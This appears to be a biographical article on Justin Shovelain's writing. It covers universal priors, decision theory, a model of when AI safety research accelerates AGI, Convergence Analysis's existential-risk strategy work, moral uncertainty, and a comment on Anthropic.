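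Vladimir Nesov suggested assigning weights to statements in a logical language instead of to programs. Shovelain tried to restate this as adding new basic terms to the language. If an exotic object E has definition D in the old language, a program that uses E loses more weight the longer D is. In the usual scheme each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit definition would reduce it to about a millionth. The oracle would start out very improbable, but evidence could raise its probability.

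Nesov asked why new terms were necessary, since a language that can define the oracle already gives it some weight. Shovelain said the new term stood for an operation the original machine couldn't perform. Nesov, whose proposed scheme had no machine, replied "What machine???", and they made no further progress.

Shovelain wasn't sure how many exotic objects the method could handle. Dai had already described one that it can't handle. A theorem of Tarski's implies that a device that decides the truth of every sentence in a language has no finite definition in that language. So D doesn't exist and has no length to measure. A richer language can define the device, but it can't define one that decides the truth of all its own sentences.

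Dai had raised the difficulty the year before, asking what an AI should use if no prior is truly universal. Yudkowsky replied under Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, that the universal prior doesn't have to assume a computable universe. It only has to predict the universe as well as any computable method does. If people can reason about oracles by computable means, their reasoning is already among the programs the prior includes. This answers the worry about prediction better than the worry about belief, because an AI could predict all of an oracle's outputs without ever giving weight to the hypothesis that they come from an oracle.

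### The decision theory offer

By the time of the sibling poll, Shovelain had offered to explain updateless decision theory. They said they looked at it somewhat differently from Dai, and asked whether people wanted an explanation. A standard example shows why one would have been welcome. Someone who can predict your choices perfectly tosses a coin. On tails they ask you for $100. On heads they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only costs you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

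Newsome thought a written version as clear as Shovelain's spoken one wouldn't need to be very long. Such a version probably never appeared. None of Shovelain's posts since 2015 explains the theory, and in later comments Shovelain often links to their own earlier writing but never to an explanation of it.

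## From early LessWrong to existential risk strategy

Shovelain's comments on LessWrong stop after the August 2010 exchange about halting oracles and resume only years later. In their profile, Shovelain lists work with MIRI, CFAR, EA Global and Founders Fund, some of which probably falls in that gap. They give no job titles, and they list kinds of work, including networking and strategy for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), without matching them to the organisations.

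An older copy of JustinShovelain's profile supports dating the start of their sixteen years of such work to 2009. In that copy, where the newest listed post is from November 2023, they gave the figure as fourteen, so they have evidently kept it up to date. This makes it more likely that they were already working with the Singularity Institute in 2009.

### Safety research that speeds up dangerous AI

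Shovelain returned to LessWrong in June 2015 with a paper written with Ozzie Gooen. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* asks when research meant to make AI safe does more harm than good. It assumes that a certain amount of research, G, remains before somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every intellectual task a person can, and another amount, F, before somebody can build a friendly one. If the capability research, G, is finished first, the AI will be unfriendly.

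A project that contributes f units of safety research and g units of capability research helps only if

f / g > F / G.

Suppose 100 units of safety work and 200 units of capability work remain, and everyone does two units of capability work for each unit of safety work, so both would finish together. A new project then adds 1 unit of safety work and 3 units of capability work. That leaves 99 and 197 units, so the ratio of remaining safety work to remaining capability work rises from 0.500 to 0.503. Capability work now finishes first, when the others have done 98.5 of the 99 remaining units of safety work. For both to still finish together, the project would have needed to add 1.5 units of safety work.

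Gooen and Shovelain thought the real situation was worse, because friendliness probably takes much more research than AGI does. In their example, friendliness takes 2,000 units of research and AGI takes 200, so a project can "leak" at most 0.1 units of capability research for each unit of safety research. A simulation of a rat leaks 0.17, which is over the limit, while a mathematics paper leaks 0.09, which is under it.

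Their second model concerns a group that takes responsibility for making sure friendly AI comes first. If the group does s units of safety research a year and leaks c units of capability research, while outsiders do S and C, it needs

s > (F / G)(c + C) − S.

If outsiders do 20 units of capability research and 10 of safety research a year, and F / G is 10, the group must do more than 190 units of safety research a year even if it leaks nothing, plus 10 more for every unit it leaks. If it leaks 10 units, it must do more than 290, so its leakage ratio must stay below about 0.034. That is much stricter than the limit of 0.1 for a single project, because the group also has to make up for what outsiders do. Delay makes the task harder. After five years of outside work alone, 1,950 units of safety research and 100 of capability research would remain, and the limit for a single project would have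 fallen from 0.1 to 0.051.

The authors called their numbers "a bit depressing" but saw some ways out. A leak matters only if it reaches whoever eventually builds AGI, so safety groups could share risky results with one another without publishing them.

Singularity Institute staff had raised a similar worry in 2011, when Karnofsky asked why they had no patents or products. They answered that useful AI know-how might help somebody build unfriendly AI. Gooen and Shovelain also took some of their premises from publications by MIRI and Yudkowsky. The wider idea of differential technological development was not unique to the institute. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety. Gooen and Shovelain added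 a way to calculate whether a given project furthers that aim.

Readers doubted that anyone could do the calculation. One compared the model to a video game in which players collect research points, whereas real progress depends on particular insights, some of which both kinds of research may need. A defender likened it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from mostly unknown factors but at least helps people see what to look for. That is a good reason to write the model down, but Gooen and Shovelain estimated neither F nor G, and without some estimate of the ratio between them, researchers can't use the rule to decide whether to publish.

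The user jessicat suggested that safety research might instead produce a recipe for turning any sufficiently capable AI into a friendly one, and that this recipe might be easier to find than AGI itself. One of the authors replied that F would then be small. jessicat agreed that the framework could handle this, but expected that using the recipe would require capabilities that were already enough to build an unfriendly AI, and that somebody would have to develop them in secret. The author found this frightening and doubted that such secrets would last more than about twenty years. The author also hoped that the paper was wrong to assume that whichever research finishes first settles the outcome. If people have a long time to work on an AGI while it develops, the model isn't very useful.

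In 2023 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner compared research to a tech tree in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*. A tech tree is the diagram in a strategy game that shows which inventions a player needs before unlocking others. Whether a result does good or harm depends on its place in the tree. The same result could be harmless while AGI still lacks some other prerequisite, but dangerous once it is the last one missing. Steiner told Shovelain that ratios summarise the results of a decision about research priorities, but hadn't helped to summarise the reasoning behind it. Shovelain replied that an underlying causal structure determines the ratios, and that a tech tree captures parts of it.

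The two pictures are compatible, but Steiner's is more useful to someone choosing a project because it focuses on what the research would make possible. The ratio better explains why a project can't be judged only by its own mix of safety and capability. Shovelain made this point in an April 2023 comment on *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post about research that helps with both. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and 3 of capability fails when F / G is 0.5 but passes when it is 0.25.

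### Convergence and strategy research

*Announcing Convergence Analysis* dates Shovelain and Kristoffersson's research collaboration to 2017–2021 and the building of an institution and a larger team to 2021–2023, so Convergence has no single founding date. In the first years, the two published some of their findings on LessWrong and the EA Forum and advised others, including Lionheart Ventures. By its relaunch in 2024, Convergence had ten people.

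Convergence Analysis says on its donation page that its main activity is building theoretical foundations for reducing existential risk, which it calls strategy research. This research aims to identify the goals and interventions that would reduce the risk most, rather than carry them out. The page covers nuclear technology and bioengineering as well as AI. On the EA Forum, the organization describes its purpose more narrowly as minimising existential risk from AI. Since the relaunch, its programs have included describing possible AI futures, starting with those in which transformative AI arrives within fifteen years, and studying specific policies such as a registry of AI chips.

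Shovelain gave a small example of the method in a January 2023 comment, suggesting that people who don't know when AGI will arrive should prioritize each possible year by the probability of AGI in that year times the difference they could make if it came then. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in an early year, when a group could cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and a 30% chance of arriving in a later year, when the group could cut it by 1. The early year scores 0.5 and the later one 0.3, so the group should give more weight to the early year, even though AGI is less likely to arrive then. Shovelain warned that people may fudge such figures to make themselves more comfortable.

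Shovelain also took up the new subject of information hazards, which are risks that come from spreading true information, such as how to make a pathogen more deadly. In February 2020 Shovelain co-wrote three posts on these hazards and other harms from ideas, including a typology and possible responses to a potentially dangerous discovery. In the 2010 discussion about sharing new ideas, the main drawback Shovelain considered was the time others would spend thinking about a bad one. By 2020 they were also considering whether a good idea might do harm. That concern more likely came from the 2015 paper, which Shovelain has since linked to the information hazard posts as complementary work.

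### Later uses of the supergoal post

LessWrong lists three later posts that link to the 2009 post on supergoals. The earliest, *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* (2019), explains how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. In its main example, Devon assigns 25% probability to a theory under which a fish curry is worth −90, because fish suffer, and 75% to one under which it is worth 10. A tofu curry is worth 5 under both. The fish curry's expected value is 0.25 × −90 + 0.75 × 10 = −15, so Devon should buy the tofu curry.

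This is the same weighted sum as in Shovelain's model, but the author took it from a 2014 thesis by the philosopher Will MacAskill. The author planned to use Shovelain's post instead as material for an article on the types and sources of moral uncertainty.

Shovelain had left open how to put different goals on a common scale. MacAskill proposed adjusting each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. In the earlier example, the agent gives goal A a weight of 0.6 and goal B a weight of 0.4. Action 1 scores 10 on A and 0 on B, and action 2 scores 0 on A and 12 on B. After the adjustment, the better action on each goal scores 1 and the other scores −1. Action 1 is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and action 2 is worth −0.2. Doubling all of B's scores no longer changes the choice, because the adjustment cancels the doubling. The drawback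 is that when there are only two actions, the agent always chooses the one that scores higher on the goal with more weight, however much is at stake for the other goal.

In the comments, Kaj Sotala, who had been a visiting fellow in 2010, objected that when parts of a person's brain disagree about what to value, the remedy is more psychological than decision-theoretic. The author replied that the source of someone's uncertainty matters for resolving it but not for choosing while it lasts. Sotala found the distinction helpful and mostly accepted it.

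A month later the same author published *Value uncertainty* (2020), which thanks Shovelain and Kristoffersson for discussions and names Shovelain's earlier work among the ideas that follow-up posts would connect to. This post resembles the 2009 list much more closely. It distinguishes between uncertainty about what a person values now, what they would value if they knew more, what they will value in the future, and what an idealised version of them would value. Shovelain had written about coming to enjoy new foods, and *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Alan, who avoids refried beans because of how they look but would like them if he tried them.

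The author also describes two situations that only look like uncertainty. People may pretend to be unsure in order to seem open to persuasion, which was also on Shovelain's list. Or they may really hold two conflicting values, in which case the weights reflect how important each value feels, not how likely it is to be the right one. This distinguishes someone who is 60% sure of a goal from someone who wants a 60–40 mixture. Shovelain had tried to make the same distinction with a mechanism for changing the weights, which works less well because a mixture can change too.

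Shovelain also cites the post, but only in passing. *How Money Fails to Track Value* (2022) lists reasons why prices depart from what people value, such as scarcity, bargaining power and the greater weight of rich people's preferences. Its argument does not depend on the 2009 post, which Shovelain links to in a parenthesis that sets aside the difference between valuing something for itself and valuing it as a means.

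Two of Shovelain's other later posts don't cite it but take up problems from it. In January 2020 Shovelain co-wrote one on using vector fields to represent preferences. Each point stands for a possible state of the world, and the arrow at that point shows which change a person would prefer. If the person has a utility function, the arrows point uphill, and nobody can walk in a circle while going uphill all the way, so circular preferences appear as arrows that go round. For instance, the arrows (1 − y, x) combine (−y, x), which circles the origin, with (1, 0), which points towards larger x. Removing the circular part leaves an ordinary preference for more x.

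The vector field handles circular preferences more neatly than the weights over several goals that Shovelain had reluctantly suggested in 2009, but it can discard something that matters. One reader argued that people should try to understand how circular preferences can be rational for a group instead of removing them. Another pointed out that if some states are impossible, the space has a hole in it, and arrows can circle the hole even with no rotation at any point.

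The other post is *Updating Utility Functions*, about an AI that refines its goal over time. Skalse and Shovelain expected such an AI to choose actions that are good on most plausible versions of the goal and to keep its options open until it is confident. As in 2009, the AI gives weights to possible goals, but the weights are now estimates of which goal is correct. The resemblance doesn't prove that Shovelain was working from the supergoal post.

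### Posts of 2025 and the comment on Anthropic

Shovelain published three long posts in 2025, which drew five comments in total. They wrote *Bounded AI might be viable*, about AI kept within limits, with Mateusz Bagiński. Later in March, Shovelain published a typology of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it. They had been interested in the law since at least late 2019, when a presentation at the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on effective altruism projects, gave them the idea of drawing it as causal diagrams. The 2022 post on money applied the law, with price as the measure and value as the target.

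The third post, in May, presented counter-considerations on AI arms races. Others at Convergence were working on the same subject. In *Convergence Analysis (org)*, Mckernon describes the group as focused on AI strategy research. The posts collected there include one by Corin Katzke and a co-author arguing that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. As of March 2026, Shovelain's profile listed no newer post.

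In an undated comment that mentions a post from April 2023, Shovelain wrote that Anthropic's contribution to safety, compared with a world without the company, "probably doesn't offset" its contribution to the AI race. Even after weighting possible futures by probability and impact, they saw more in which Anthropic makes the race worse than in which its safety advantage over companies like OpenAI and DeepMind is critical.

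Shovelain's comparison with a world without Anthropic applies the 2015 paper's question to a whole company. It improves on the paper's rule, which adds up what a project contributes but leaves out whether somebody else would have done the same work anyway. The judgement is also harder to check, because it requires a guess about what Anthropic's staff and investors would have done instead, and Shovelain gave no figures.

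Shovelain thought the company had more freedom to act than it seemed to believe. For example, it could put 30% of its funds into safety research, which investors might hardly notice if the company presented it well. They also offered a list of ways to make an AGI company safer, which they had used when advising startups. The list covers who owns the company, whom it hires and what it commits to in advance, such as shutting down or turning to less capable products if dangerous AGI becomes possible before safe AGI.
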